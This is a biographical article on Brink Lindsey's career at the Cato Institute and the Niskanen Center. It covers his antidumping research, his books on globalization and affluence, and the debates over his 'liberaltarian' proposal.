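# Brink Lindsey: his career and ideas, from the Cato Institute to the Niskanen Center

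## Legal training and the case for free trade

Brink Lindsey is an American policy writer who trained as a lawyer and spent most of his career at the Cato Institute, a research organization in Washington, arguing for free trade and smaller government. Since 2017 he has worked at the Niskanen Center, also in Washington, where he is a senior vice president. His six books range from a technical attack on import duties to *The Permanent Problem* (2026), on how to live well once material need is met. The dates below come from his biographies at the Cato Institute, the Niskanen Center and Cato Unbound, a web magazine he created, or, where those give no date, from his autobiographical essay *Libertarian roots revisited* (2023).

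| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| After Harvard Law School | Trade lawyer in private practice |
| Before 1998 | Cato: director of regulatory studies, senior editor of *Regulation* magazine; then a few more years at his old law firm |
| 1998–2004 | Cato: founding director of the Center for Trade Policy Studies |
| Until 2010 | Cato: vice president for research |
| 2010–2012 | Kauffman Foundation: senior scholar |
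| 2012–2017 | Cato again, working mainly on slow economic growth |
| 2017 onward | Niskanen Center: first director of its Open Society Project, now senior vice president |

Cato is a libertarian think tank, funded mostly by donors, whose staff study policy and try to influence policymakers through papers, books, newspaper articles and briefings for members of Congress. Libertarians believe government should do very little beyond protecting people and property from force and fraud. Lindsey worked under the libertarian label for decades, dropping it only after he moved to Niskanen, but from his mid-twenties he described himself more exactly as a classical liberal. He favored free markets and limited government, with room for light regulation and a modest safety net. The practical difference was smaller than it sounds, because he still thought the existing American welfare state was a "run-amok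 Leviathan" that needed drastic cuts. "Liberal" can also mislead American readers, who usually take it to mean someone left of center. Lindsey told Jonathan Rauch, in the interview *The best books on Traditional and Liberal Conservatism*, that both kinds of liberal see John Stuart Mill as a common ancestor.

### From Rand to Hayek

This account of how Lindsey reached these views comes from his own writing some forty years later. In the summer of 1978, midway through high school, he read *Atlas Shrugged* on his parents' recommendation. In Ayn Rand's novel, the most capable people go on strike and the economy collapses. Lindsey recalls that the plot appealed to him as a clever boy whom other children picked on. Rand also gave him an explanation for the gloom of the 1970s, which she traced to the spread of the principles behind communism. He called himself a student of Objectivism, her philosophy,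 and remained one through college.

His doubts began with his senior thesis at Princeton, on the political philosophy of the revolutionary pamphleteer Thomas Paine. Lindsey wanted to know how a writer who sounded so fiercely libertarian had become an early advocate of the welfare state. Paine wrote *The Rights of Man* in answer to Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, so Lindsey read Burke, expecting many glaring errors. He found a few, but he was impressed by Burke's precise argument about how little reason can do when people try to rebuild a society from scratch. The next fall, at Harvard Law School, his classmate David Frum urged him to read F. A. Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty*.

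Rand and Hayek both defended free markets, but on almost entirely different grounds. Rand started from axioms she took to be self-evident and deduced that laissez-faire capitalism is morally superior to the alternatives. If her axioms and deductions are right, that is true everywhere, and even a modest safety net is wrong in principle. Hayek argued that nobody knows enough to redesign a whole society, because it is too complex for any one mind to grasp and depends on practices that people arrived at by trial and error. His argument is a reason to distrust sweeping plans, but it leaves open whether a particular regulation does more good than harm. Lindsey judged Hayek's argument the firmer foundation, and after accepting it he stopped insisting on a "minimal state" of courts, police and armed forces.

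### Trade lawyer and trade advocate

After Harvard, Lindsey went into private practice and, in his word, "wandered" into international trade regulation. He represented foreign exporters whom American competitors had accused of "unfair trade." The work paid well, suited his convictions and took him around East Asia, most often to Thailand, where he later settled. He was also sending articles and book reviews to conservative and libertarian publications. They were regularly rejected, but he eventually built a portfolio that got him his first job at Cato, helping the economist William Niskanen, for whom the Niskanen Center is named, edit *Regulation*. He then went back to his old law firm because he "hadn't fully scratched the lawyer itch," and later returned to Cato to run its new trade center.

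Cato's position on trade was more radical than that of most free traders. Governments usually lower tariffs in exchange for access to each other's markets. Cato advised Congress to cut or abolish US trade barriers without waiting for other countries, and put the antidumping law first on its list. Lindsey, who knew that law from the defendant's side, wrote *Trade Policy in the Dumps* (1998) in his first year running the center. In it he attacked the US Trade Representative for defending antidumping rules at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the body that administers international trade treaties.

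### How an antidumping duty works

An antidumping duty is an extra tariff on imports that officials judge were sold below their "normal value," usually the price in the exporter's home market. By April 2001 the United States had antidumping duties, or the related duties that offset foreign subsidies, on about 265 items from 40 countries. That made it easily the world's largest user of these duties, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Antidumping*.

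*The U.S. Antidumping Law* (Lindsey 1999) describes the procedure at the time. American producers file a petition, and two bodies must rule in their favor. The Department of Commerce decides whether the goods are selling at dumped prices, and the International Trade Commission decides whether the imports are causing or threatening "material injury" to the domestic industry. Lindsey focused his criticism on the Commerce Department's role.

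Commerce begins with the exporter's prices in America and at home, and subtracts freight, commissions and other selling expenses from both. If home sales come to less than 5 percent of American sales, it uses prices in a third country. If it can't use those either, it uses "constructed value," which is the cost of production plus an allowance for profit. When more than 20 percent of a model's home sales fall below full cost, Commerce discards those sales, which raises the average home price. For China and the former Soviet bloc, it ignored local prices altogether and valued the factory's inputs at prices from a "surrogate" market economy. If an exporter fails to supply all the data, Commerce bases the margin on "facts available," generally the allegations in the American producers' own petition.

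The last step is to turn the price differences into a single percentage. Take an exporter whose home price is 100, and who sells one unit in America at 90 and another at 110. The first sale is 10 below normal value and the second is 10 above it. On average the exporter charges the same in both countries:

(10 − 10) / 200 = 0 percent

Under the practice that trade lawyers call zeroing, Commerce counts the second sale's margin as zero instead of minus 10:

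(10 + 0) / 200 = 5 percent

The exporter now owes a 5 percent duty. Any firm whose prices vary will make some sales above its home average and some below, so ordinary price variation can count as dumping under this method. *U.S. antidumping*, a later study by outside economists, also concludes from economic theory that zeroing adds more to a firm's duty when its export prices are more volatile.

### Recalculating the government's margins

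For his 1999 study, Lindsey read every final ruling that the Commerce Department had made by the end of 1998 in antidumping investigations opened since January 1995. There were 141 rulings on individual companies, from 49 investigations, and Commerce had found dumping in 107 of the rulings. Supporters of the antidumping law said that it caught firms exploiting a protected home market, and only a comparison of home and American prices bears on that claim. Commerce had relied on such a comparison alone in 4 of the 141 rulings, and had found dumping in 2 of those. Another 25 dumping findings combined such a comparison with methods based on cost. Thirty-six findings rested on "facts available", with an average margin of 95.58 percent, compared with 44.68 percent for all the rulings.

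He also obtained the confidential records of three companies and reran their margins with one rule changed at a time.

| Company and product | Change to the method | Commerce's margin | Recalculated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISSI, memory chips from Taiwan | Compare prices only with prices | 7.56% | 2.74% |
| Dieng/Surya Jaya, mushrooms from Indonesia | Leave out the added profit | 7.94% | 4.88% |
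| Dieng/Surya Jaya, mushrooms from Indonesia | Let negative margins offset positive ones | 7.94% | 0% |
| Liaoning, steel plate from China | Leave out the added profit | 17.33% | 5.43% |

The profit allowance mattered because Commerce often set it very high. In a case about dinnerware from Taiwan, the department assumed a normal profit of 25.77 percent of sales, in a year when the equivalent American industry earned 5.23 percent.

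Lindsey published a larger recalculation in 2002 with Dan Ikenson, who had spent most of the 1990s as an antidumping analyst at trade law practices before joining Cato in 2000, according to The Cipher Brief's profile *Dan Ikenson*. Their paper, *Antidumping 101* (2002), used the case records of 18 rulings. The Cato Institute's *Zeroing* (2004), a bulletin that draws heavily on their work, gives results for 18 rulings, calculated with the case data and Commerce's computer programs. Zeroing had raised the margin in 17 of the 18. Without it, those 17 margins would have been 86.41 percent lower on average, and in 5 cases the overall margin would have been negative. *Antidumping 101* also describes a hypothetical widget maker that charges 13.96 percent more in America than at home and still receives a dumping margin of 7.37 percent. Lindsey and Ikenson made the case at book length in *Antidumping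 Exposed* (2003), which Clayton Yeutter, a former US Trade Representative, endorsed.

The sample of eighteen rulings is small and, because the price data are confidential, presumably limited to cases whose records the researchers could get. The 86 percent is therefore not an estimate for American antidumping cases in general. Lindsey had also earned his living on the exporters' side. Still, the test of zeroing was well controlled, because it used the government's data and programs and changed only one rule between the two runs.

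### The case for the law, and the reply

Serious defenders of antidumping law relied on arguments other than predatory pricing, in which a firm sells cheaply to ruin its rivals and then raises prices. The trade analyst Greg Mastel, whom Lindsey quotes at length, conceded that only a handful of recent cases involved it. He argued that when a firm keeps charging more at home than abroad, its home market must be protected, and the profits made there pay for the low export prices. If the home market were open, someone would buy the cheap exports and ship them back until the prices met. Barry Solarz of the American Iron and Steel Institute argued similarly that less efficient foreign producers use subsidies and closed markets to gain an artificial advantage, and Lindsey replied to him in *Anti-Dumping Law Discriminatory*. The US government told the WTO that the rules were meant to give countries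 a remedy when other governments' industrial policies distorted competition, not to promote consumer welfare or efficiency.

Lindsey's study examined whether Commerce was finding artificial advantages, without disputing that such advantages might deserve a remedy. The foreign tariff exceeded the American one by more than 10 percentage points in only 3 of the 18 investigations that made at least some use of prices in the exporter's home market. Because tariffs are a crude measure of how closed a market is, he also searched the US government's annual list of foreign trade barriers and found allegations that might be relevant in 2 of the 18. Of the 26 investigations that used constructed value, only 4 covered products for which Commerce had also found a foreign subsidy.

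He added that prices differ between countries for ordinary commercial reasons. A brand may be famous at home and unknown abroad, and a manufacturer gets a lower price from Wal-Mart than from a family wholesaler. Resellers do not always eliminate these differences, even in an open market like the United States. Importers bring billions of dollars of "gray-market" goods into the country every year without the trademark owner's permission, because those goods cost more there than elsewhere. Losses also prove little, since 45 percent of the American corporations that filed tax returns for 1995 reported no net income.

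Some defenders make a political argument that can hold even if these criticisms are right. The Alliance for American Manufacturing (2017) calls trade remedies a "vital relief valve" for a world that has opened its markets quickly. On this view, voters and legislators tolerate low tariffs because an industry in trouble can seek protection. *Dumping: Still a Problem in International Trade* adds that the heaviest users of the duties were countries with relatively open markets. Even a later Cato commentary, *Rhetoric vs. Reality*, explains the law as a compromise in which rich countries lowered their tariffs on condition that they could keep such duties.

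Lindsey's figures do not settle that argument, because price data cannot show whether duties on blameless exporters win votes in Congress for an otherwise open economy. The figures do undermine the claim that the duties are fair, and economists with no stake in the cases agreed. N. Gregory Mankiw and Phillip Swagel, who both served on the Council of Economic Advisers under George W. Bush, wrote in *Antidumping: The Third Rail of Trade Policy* that the fairness rhetoric "bears little relation to economic reality." Lindsey and Ikenson also pointed out that American firms and consumers pay more for the goods, and in *Coming Home to Roost* (2001) they warned that other countries were adopting similar laws and using them against American exporters. Their own proposal was milder than Cato's advice to Congress. *Reforming the Antidumping Agreement* (2002) lists 21 changes that would keep antidumping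 laws but confine them to the practices their supporters condemn. Lindsey and Ikenson also gave this narrower aim as their answer to the complaint that reform would "weaken" American law.

WTO judges came to share their view of zeroing, ruling against the European Union's version in 2001 and the American one in 2004. Prusa and Vermulst (2009) report that defenders of the practice replied that it was long-standing and that the WTO's antidumping agreement did not clearly forbid it. By 2013 Commerce had stopped zeroing in the investigations that open a case, though Justia's summary of *Union Steel v. United States* (2013) concerns its use in a later review of the duties. Antidumping decisions like these became one of the main American grievances against the WTO's appeals body, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Remedies* (2020).

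### Against the Dead Hand

In his 2002 book, *Against the Dead Hand*, Lindsey examined why the world economy had opened up since about 1980 and whether it would stay open. He had tried out the central idea in a 1996 magazine article, *Big Mistake*, and set out the historical argument at length in *The Decline and Fall of the First Global Economy* (2001).

He began by pointing out that globalization had happened before. In 1913 merchandise trade was about 12 percent of output in the industrialized countries, a level they did not reach again until the 1970s. Steamships and railroads had made this possible, and real freight rates on Atlantic export routes fell 70 percent between 1840 and 1910. The open economy ended with the First World War even though the technology remained, so technology alone cannot explain when economies open.

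Lindsey thought beliefs had changed because big companies had shown how much planning could achieve inside a firm. From the 1870s onward, he argued, reformers and rulers concluded that whole nations should be run the same way, with control from the top instead of competition. He called this the Industrial Counterrevolution. He used the term broadly, to include Bismarck's Germany, the British Fabians, the modern regulatory state, communism and fascism, but insisted that these differed enormously in moral character.

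Planning the domestic economy then required governments to control imports. When a government sets a minimum wage in an industry, cheap imports soon threaten the jobs it meant to improve. Edward Bellamy, the American utopian novelist, applied this reasoning to his ideal nation, where a government bureau would decide which foreign goods the country needed. Germany raised its tariffs in 1879, and much of Europe did the same over the next two decades.

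Lindsey's argument depends mostly on his next premise, that planning failed so badly that governments had to abandon it, and globalization followed. He denied that computers or the Internet had forced the change, since China broke up its collective farms and Chile's free-market economists, the "Chicago Boys," made their reforms before either technology mattered. He also denied that the philosophy of free markets had won leaders over. Politicians such as Carlos Menem in Argentina and Alberto Fujimori in Peru changed course out of economic necessity. Lindsey called the whole movement a "blind pragmatist lurch" in an interview for Virginia Postrel's New York Times column *Globalism and the Liberal Model* (2002).

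The "dead hand" is what planning left behind, such as farm subsidies, banks that lend on political instruction, and courts that investors cannot trust. South Korea's government had used banks to fund the country's big conglomerates, and outside financiers did not ask whether the investments would be profitable. Lindsey blamed the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s on such arrangements, while critics of globalization blamed free markets. In Argentina, Menem liberalized the economy but did nothing to restore judges' independence. Lindsey called the struggle for free markets uncertain because these leftovers cause breakdowns in half-reformed economies, people blame the breakdowns on the reforms, and few of the leaders in charge ever believed in markets. He still expected markets to prevail, because their opponents had no other workable program.

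Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that the attempt to create a self-regulating market had led to the catastrophes of his time. Lindsey called arguments of this kind "an almost perfect inversion of the truth."

Reviewers who also favored markets found weak points in the book. Christian Gillitzer (2002), writing in the Australian journal *Policy*, thought that Lindsey had understated the role of technology, since each wave of innovation makes the gap between free and planned economies more obvious and so pushes the planned ones toward reform. He also suspected that collectivism had different causes in different countries. John R. Hanson II, in a review for the Independent Institute, was more critical, but judged the book a qualified success. He found Lindsey's concept of the Industrial Counterrevolution "reductive." He wrote that people lost faith in markets largely because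 of the Great Depression, and that a macroeconomic collapse does not fit naturally under that heading.

Lindsey's answer depends on the First World War. He acknowledged that tariffs were still fairly modest in 1914, averaging under 10 percent in Britain, France and Germany, and that trade had kept growing despite them. He treated the breakdown of the 1930s as a delayed consequence of the war, which he believed collectivist and nationalist thinking had helped cause. If such thinking did not help cause the war, his theory explains a slowdown in trade before 1914 but little of the collapse afterwards.

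Hanson also complained that Lindsey used stories and interviews to show that the dead hand persisted but never measured its strength, and that he gave his reasons for optimism in only one brief chapter. Hanson suggested that readers consult the published indexes of economic freedom, which might persuade them that the obstacles were larger than Lindsey thought. He also doubted that governments would be rational enough to keep choosing markets merely because nothing else worked, and he noted that Latin American governments already seemed to be reconsidering.

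## The proposed alliance of libertarians and liberals

In *Against the Dead Hand*, Lindsey expected markets to survive mainly because the alternatives had failed. His next book, *The Age of Abundance* (2007), gave a more cheerful reason, at least for the United States: people want more freedom as they get richer. By then he was Cato's vice president for research and the founding editor of Cato Unbound, where invited critics reply to an author's thesis. He drew on the same reading of American history when he proposed that libertarians leave their old alliance with conservatives and try working with liberals.

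### What affluence did to left and right

Lindsey summarized the book for Cato Unbound in *The Libertarian Center* (2007). He relied on the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who compared values across dozens of countries. Inglehart found that people who can take survival for granted care more about expressing themselves and defer less to any authority, including churches and parents. Lindsey argued that mass prosperity after the Second World War had changed Americans in this way. Growth also changed society more directly. Farm machinery pushed black workers off the land and out of the South, which he believed made the civil rights movement possible, and household appliances encouraged feminism.

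In the 1960s Americans reacted to these changes in two opposite ways. The counterculture embraced civil rights, sexual freedom and environmentalism, but many of its members despised the businesses and middle-class habits that had produced the wealth. Evangelical Protestants and other traditionalists defended business and middle-class habits, but the new freedoms appalled them. Lindsey thought each side was half right. He told Rauch that conservatives had responded to real mistakes on the left, such as growing welfare dependency and rising crime, and had made the liberal social changes last by correcting those mistakes.

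After the crisis of the 1970s, the United States also scrapped most controls on prices and market entry in transportation, energy, communications and finance. Lindsey argued that a simple mass-production economy can grow while big companies, big unions and government run it together, but that further growth depends on outsiders trying new ideas.

Lindsey concluded that most Americans ended up somewhere between the two camps, keeping their patriotism and work ethic but dropping their parents' views on race and sex. In 1987, 51 percent of Americans thought schools should fire teachers known to be homosexual, and by 2007 only 28 percent did. Trust in government fell from 73 percent in 1958 to 28 percent in 2006. In a 2003 survey, 58 percent of Americans thought freedom to pursue their own goals mattered more than a government guarantee that nobody is in need, compared with 39 percent of Germans.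 Lindsey called this middle ground the "libertarian center." He admitted that only about 2 percent of Americans described themselves as libertarians, and that the costliest government programs were still popular.

### The argument over the center

Matthew Yglesias, then an editor at The Atlantic, agreed with Lindsey that the country had changed for the better, but in *The Unlibertarian Center* (2007) he denied that it had done so by libertarian means. The Civil Rights Act restricted what owners could do with their property, and Barry Goldwater, whose 1964 presidential campaign was about as libertarian as a major party's is likely to be, opposed it. Feminists and gay rights campaigners also wanted laws that restrict employers and landlords. Yglesias then used Inglehart's finding against Lindsey, arguing that if secure people become individualists, some of the credit belongs to the social insurance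 programs that made them secure.

Jonah Goldberg of National Review objected from the right. He wrote that many self-described libertarians want government out of the things they care about and are happy to have it everywhere else. He thought Lindsey had taken liberals' talk of tolerance too literally, since they also supported racial quotas, hate-crime laws and limits on campaign spending. In a second essay, *Liberals: Wrong on More Than Just Economics* (2007), he argued that collectivists who could no longer win on economics would turn to public health and the environment. He also distrusted Lindsey's theory because it had history moving toward exactly what Lindsey wanted.

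Lindsey conceded that antidiscrimination, safety and environmental rules had multiplied, and that most people's dislike of big government was selective. But he still claimed that government had reduced its control over market competition and personal life. He described the newer regulations as "side-constraints" on business. An airline must obey hiring rules, for instance, but it can set its own fares. Other critics had pointed out that politicians were winning elections with economic populism and social conservatism. Lindsey replied that these were short-term swings within the longer trend he was describing.

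The narrower claim is reasonable as history, but it doesn't show that there is a bloc of voters who value freedom. Julian Sanchez, a libertarian writer and the third critic in the exchange, pointed out that governments dropped price controls because the controls had failed, which could have happened without any change in what Americans believed. He added that when one party wants more government control of something, the middle will look libertarian beside it almost by definition. Rich people may also choose more regulation, as they do when they give up some growth for clean air.

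Lindsey replied that affluence affects policy regardless of what people believe. He argued that richer societies are more diverse, so people resist having one group's morality imposed on them, and that advanced economies need flexible markets to keep growing. His argument concerns limits on government and gives little reason to expect many votes for a libertarian program.

Yglesias expected government's role in health care to keep growing. Lindsey doubted that the country could afford it, because federal taxes had stayed between 17 and 21 percent of national output since 1960 while the cost of existing programs was expected to rise sharply. Yglesias was right about the next few years, since Congress passed Barack Obama's health insurance law in 2010.

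### Hayek and Rawls

Lindsey proposed the alliance before the book came out. The New Republic, a liberal magazine, published his essay *Liberaltarians* in December 2006, a month after Democrats won control of Congress. He credits the title to an anonymous headline writer, and Reason's *Contributors* (2010) reports that Lindsey found the sound of the word "grotesque."

Since the 1950s many libertarians had belonged to a coalition with social conservatives. Frank Meyer, an early writer for National Review, supplied its theory, fusionism, which held that virtue counts only when people choose it freely, so limited government serves tradition as well as liberty. Lindsey thought the Republicans had wrecked this coalition under George W. Bush. Federal spending was growing faster than at any time since Lyndon Johnson's presidency, and the party was concentrating on border walls and a constitutional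 ban on gay marriage. He cited a Cato study by David Boaz and David Kirby, who classed 13 percent of voting-age Americans as libertarian-leaning. Bush's share of their votes had fallen from 72 percent in 2000 to 59 percent in 2004.

Lindsey proposed a new fusionism with liberals, based on "some kind of reconciliation between Hayek and Rawls." Hayek argued that prices and competition make use of scattered knowledge that no planner could collect. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that fair rules are those people would choose without knowing their own place in society, and that economic inequalities must benefit the worst off. Lindsey did not explain in the essay how the two theories fit together, but he described a practical bargain. Government would stop restricting competition so that the economy could grow, and would spend part of the gains on the poor and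 on people hurt by economic change. Both sides would judge economic policies by whether they work.

The bargain required smaller concessions from Hayek's followers than from some other libertarians. As Brian Doherty pointed out in *Libertarianism* (2007), Hayek accepted a government income floor, while the anarchist economist Murray Rothbard would not have.

Lindsey thought liberals and libertarians already agreed on freer immigration, softer drug laws and civil liberties. On economics he began with farm subsidies, which raise poor families' grocery bills and go mostly to agribusiness. Oxfam was already campaigning against them alongside free-market groups. He also wanted to shift taxes from work, saving and investment to consumption, especially of energy. Al Gore had proposed swapping payroll taxes for carbon taxes, and Mankiw, Bush's former adviser, wanted a higher gasoline tax.

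The hard part of the proposal was Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programs for older Americans. Together with Medicaid, the health program for the poor, they were on course to grow from about 9 percent of national output to about 15 percent by 2030. Lindsey argued that insurance exists to cover risks, whereas growing old and needing a doctor are near certainties. He would have kept public pensions for the elderly poor, and public health care for the poor and for people facing catastrophic bills. Everyone else would pay for old age mainly from private savings.

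### Why both sides refused

The best-known rejection was Jonathan Chait's *Kiss Me, Cato*, in the same magazine. Chait argued that few of the supposed libertarian voters were really libertarian, because people who tell pollsters they want less government still want Social Security and Medicare. He also noted that Bush lost libertarian voters between 2000 and 2004 but increased his share of the total vote by almost 3 percentage points, so whatever drove libertarians away had apparently pleased more people than it offended. Chait added that the growth Lindsey credited with liberalizing America had happened mostly under liberal big government.

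Chait also had a good answer on insurance. People may know that they will grow old, but they don't know how long they will be retired or how much they will earn beforehand, and Social Security covers those risks. Private health insurance, meanwhile, had left 45 million people uninsured. Lindsey's argument shows at most that reaching retirement is predictable. It doesn't address the risk of outliving one's savings, which is a standard reason for having public pensions. Borrowing a line from Michael Corleone, the mafia boss in the *Godfather* films, Chait ended by offering libertarians "nothing" and saying they should vote Democratic anyway as the lesser evil.

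Libertarians had the opposite complaint. A History News Network blogger, relying on a Washington Post column about the essay, objected in *Liberaltarians, Anyone?* (2006) that Lindsey wanted only to contain government, when libertarians were supposed to shrink it. Another critic, on the economics site Econlib (2006), compared bringing Hayek and Rawls to this fight to "walking into a gunfight holding a fork and spoon," and thought liberals too accommodating toward militant Islam.

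Some friendlier readers took the essay as an invitation to talk. A writer on the Cato Institute's blog doubted that Lindsey was telling libertarians to switch parties, since few libertarians read *The New Republic*. In *Libertarian Coalitions* (2010), Sanchez conceded that the essay reads as a plan for a near-term political alliance. By March 2007, Lindsey admitted that the alliance's immediate prospects were poor. He suggested organizing "fiscally conservative, socially liberal" voters as a group that both parties would have to court.

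### A movement expecting the end of the world

Lindsey also thought libertarians made poor allies because of the way they argued. In *Post-apocalyptic libertarianism*, written for Cato Unbound in March 2007, he traced the problem to the movement's founders, who had predicted disaster. Hayek warned of a road to serfdom, the economist Ludwig von Mises saw no stable position between laissez-faire and socialism, and Rand imagined the disaster in *Atlas Shrugged*. People who expect a collapse, he argued, state their principles as starkly as possible and keep the group pure instead of looking for compromises.

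The 1970s seemed to prove libertarians right about big government. Then politicians adopted a few libertarian reforms, the economy boomed for a quarter of a century, and big government survived. Lindsey concluded that even a partly free economy can withstand a lot of bad policy. He wanted libertarians to accept compromise and gradual gains, and to spend their time persuading outsiders rather than attacking fellow libertarians who departed from doctrine.

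The economist Tyler Cowen went further in the same exchange, arguing that libertarian successes make countries richer and that richer countries buy more government, so libertarians should accept the welfare state as a consequence of their success. Lindsey agreed that the welfare state would stay, but he still wanted to redirect it from the middle class to the poor. Virginia Postrel, a former editor of Reason, thought Lindsey's advice would also be hard to follow because subtle arguments don't excite donors.

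### Leaving the right

In his 2023 essay Lindsey listed his reasons for leaving the political right. Learning how many people the United States imprisons made him think harder about the legacy of slavery and segregation. He gave up the libertarian belief that only government coercion makes people unfree, concluding that social norms can too. The debate over inequality led him to admit that growth wasn't helping everyone as he had expected. He came to see the Iraq War as "a dreadful mistake," and he recoiled from a populism that had turned against immigrants and defended torture. He doesn't believe he voted for any Democrat from 1980 through 2004, or for any Republican since.

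His writing from those years supports some of these reasons better than others. Populism and Bush's record come up throughout the 2006 essay. On inequality, though, he was still mocking the left in July 2007 for its "endlessly repeated statistics" about incomes and insisting that Americans had "never had it so good." In the 2006 essay he called for a rethink of "draconian" drug policies but did not mention mass incarceration. Inequality and mass incarceration probably explain how far he moved later better than why he first looked for new allies.

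The change on Iraq is well documented. In November 2002, Lindsey debated an invasion with the political scientist John Mueller for *Reason*. Mueller called the Iraqi regime feeble and recommended waiting it out. Lindsey replied in *No More 9/11s* that Iraq reportedly had large stocks of biological weapons, was at most a few years from a nuclear bomb, and might secretly arm terrorists. He would have supported military action even if the September 11 attacks had never happened. He also hoped that a reasonably liberal Iraq would become a model for the region, which was surprising for an admirer of Hayek's warnings about rebuilding societies. In a follow-up, *Weighing the Risks*, he tried to explain why libertarian caution about government did not carry over to war. He argued that markets correct themselves but "there's no invisible hand in foreign affairs," so each case has to be judged by its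 own risks.

By about mid-2006 he wanted American troops out. In a commentary for the Cato Institute he wrote that he had been wrong about the weapons, had failed to foresee the insurgency and had trusted the Bush administration too much. He still wouldn't say that he would have opposed the invasion: "Honestly, I don't know." He also denied any deep philosophical change. The following year he told readers, in words that Reason quoted, that he had "completely lost faith in preventive war" as a way to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that he might vote Democratic in 2008. The flat verdict of 2023 leaves out this stage, when he regretted the occupation but not clearly the invasion. Cato's foreign policy scholars had opposed the war from the start, so he was moving toward his employer's position.

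Lindsey made his sharpest attack on the right in the 2010 Reason debate *Where Do Libertarians Belong?* The Tea Party, a protest movement against Obama's policies, had revived the language of small government, but Lindsey did not believe it was sincere. He cited a New York Times poll in which 57 percent of Tea Party supporters viewed Bush favorably and 82 percent called illegal immigration a very serious problem. He argued that anyone serious about cutting spending would want to restructure Medicare, but that Republicans had posed as its defenders during the fight over Obama's health law and the Tea Party had barely objected.

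Lindsey no longer wanted an alliance with the left either, calling the left "no more viable a home" for libertarians than the right. He argued that libertarians should claim the political center and cooperate equally with each side, issue by issue. Goldberg answered that only the right took free-market economics seriously. Matt Kibbe, president of the activist group FreedomWorks, thought Lindsey should welcome the most promising popular revolt against big government in a generation.

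### The departure from Cato

In August 2010, while that debate was on newsstands, news broke that Lindsey was leaving Cato for the Kauffman Foundation. Will Wilkinson, a Cato scholar who was writing a book with him about free markets and progressive goals, was leaving too. In the Slate article *A Purge at the Cato Institute?* (2010), the journalist David Weigel noted that the two men were among the Cato scholars most sympathetic to liberals, and that in July Lindsey had published a biting review of a book by Arthur Brooks, president of the conservative American Enterprise Institute. Wilkinson declined to discuss the matter.

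According to *Weigel: Is Cato Purging Their Liberal Bridge-Builders?* (2010), Cato said it did not usually comment on personnel, but a spokesperson forwarded a staff e-mail from its president, Ed Crane. The e-mail is Cato's nearest thing to an official account of Lindsey's departure. Crane thanked Lindsey for his work over nearly two decades and called the new job "a terrific opportunity," but did not mention any disagreement.

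David Frum, Lindsey's friend from law school, had "zero doubt" that Cato had forced both men out. In *The Purge at Cato* (2010), he cited the timing, the two men's silence and the coolness of Crane's e-mail, which he thought a strange way to say goodbye to a vice president. Frum had lost his own job at the American Enterprise Institute that March and saw a pattern. On the left, John Q (2010), in *Contretemps at Cato*, discussed the departures alongside a New Yorker article about efforts by the Koch brothers, major donors to Cato, to bring it closer to the Republicans. The article and the departures coincided, but that is not evidence that the donors were involved.

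The law professor Ilya Somin, who disclosed an unpaid position at Cato, found the theory unconvincing. He pointed out in *The Cato Institute's Supposed "Purge" of the Liberaltarians* (2010) that Cato was still attacking conservatives on Afghanistan and other issues, and that Lindsey had just written an essay disavowing an alliance with the left. But Lindsey had also told libertarians in that essay to cut their ties with conservatives, which weakens Somin's second point.

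Thirteen years later, Lindsey gave a one-sentence account of his departure, writing that tensions with Cato's senior leadership "grew to the point that I left." This confirms a conflict, and he mentions it just after describing his liberaltarian ideas. It is unclear whether Cato dismissed him, pressed him to go or lost him to a better offer, and there is no evidence that donors played a part. According to Reason's *Brink Lindsey and Will Wilkinson Leaving Cato*, his job at Kauffman was to find reforms that would revive innovation, business creation and hiring after the recession. He was back at Cato by 2012.

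## Captured rules, slow growth and the move to Niskanen

Lindsey's time at the Kauffman Foundation was short. By his account, a "board coup" ousted the president who had hired him and left Lindsey with no future there. In 2012 he returned to Cato, where he tried to "stay out of trouble" by studying why the American economy was growing so slowly.

That October, Princeton University Press published his short e-book *Human Capitalism*, and an expanded hardcover followed in 2013. Lindsey had already written about how wealth changes a culture in *The Age of Abundance*. In the new book, he examined the culture that makes wealth possible and why some families acquire more of it than others.

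In a blog post also titled *Human Capitalism*, Lindsey (2012) argues that as an economy grows, work becomes more specialized and people deal with more strangers. They cope by thinking abstractly, which includes reading, calculating, following general rules and giving up something now for the sake of an imagined future self. Economists call such skills and habits human capital. As evidence that Americans had adapted, Lindsey notes that the share of young people finishing high school rose from about 6 percent in 1900 to 75 percent by 2012. Over the same period, managers and professionals grew from 10 percent of the workforce to 35 percent. Raw IQ scores had risen too.

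Lindsey thought the same process had driven the classes apart. Professionals practice abstract thinking all day and pass the habit on to their children, while most working-class jobs demand less of it. In the early twentieth century there were more capable people than elite jobs, and the jobs went mainly to white men from the right families. Growing complexity made this exclusion too costly, so class differences narrowed for a few decades. Then demand for skill kept rising, and professional parents prepared their children more intensively than ever. Among other families, divorce and single motherhood spread, which he believed made it harder for children to develop these skills. The remedy he stressed most was making public schools compete for students.

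Stewart (2013), reviewing *Human Capitalism* for Times Higher Education, objected to blaming inequality on cultural attitudes. She disagreed with Lindsey about why so few people move up and what to do about it. His national figures show schooling and office work growing together, but they can't settle the disagreement, because well-off parents give their children money as well as habits and the figures don't separate the two. Lindsey himself called the skills gap a big reason for rising inequality but not the only one.

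### Why growth was getting harder

In October 2013 Cato published Lindsey's paper *Why Growth Is Getting Harder*. Economic growth comes from people working more, becoming more skilled, investing more or finding better ways to produce things. Lindsey argued that in the twentieth century, strength in one of these sources usually offset weakness in another. In passages quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Brink Lindsey predicts a slowdown of economic growth* (2013), he wrote that all four had now weakened together, though any of the trends "could reverse direction tomorrow."

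Lindsey (2015) noted in *Low-Hanging Fruit* that output per person had grown by an average of 1.96 percent a year from 1870 to 2010, but leading forecasters now expected between 1.05 and 1.63 percent. Small differences compound, so an economy growing at 2 percent a year will be 16 percent larger after 30 years than one growing at 1.5 percent. He told progressives that they needed growth as much as anyone, because ordinary workers' pay had risen strongly only in the late 1990s, when the economy was booming.

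Equitable Growth's *Is Growth Getting Harder?* (2013), a long review of this literature, was more optimistic. It suggested that Lindsey and others had mistaken political failures to share income and keep up demand for a failure to invest and innovate. Lindsey granted that economists still disagreed about how much of the slump was temporary.

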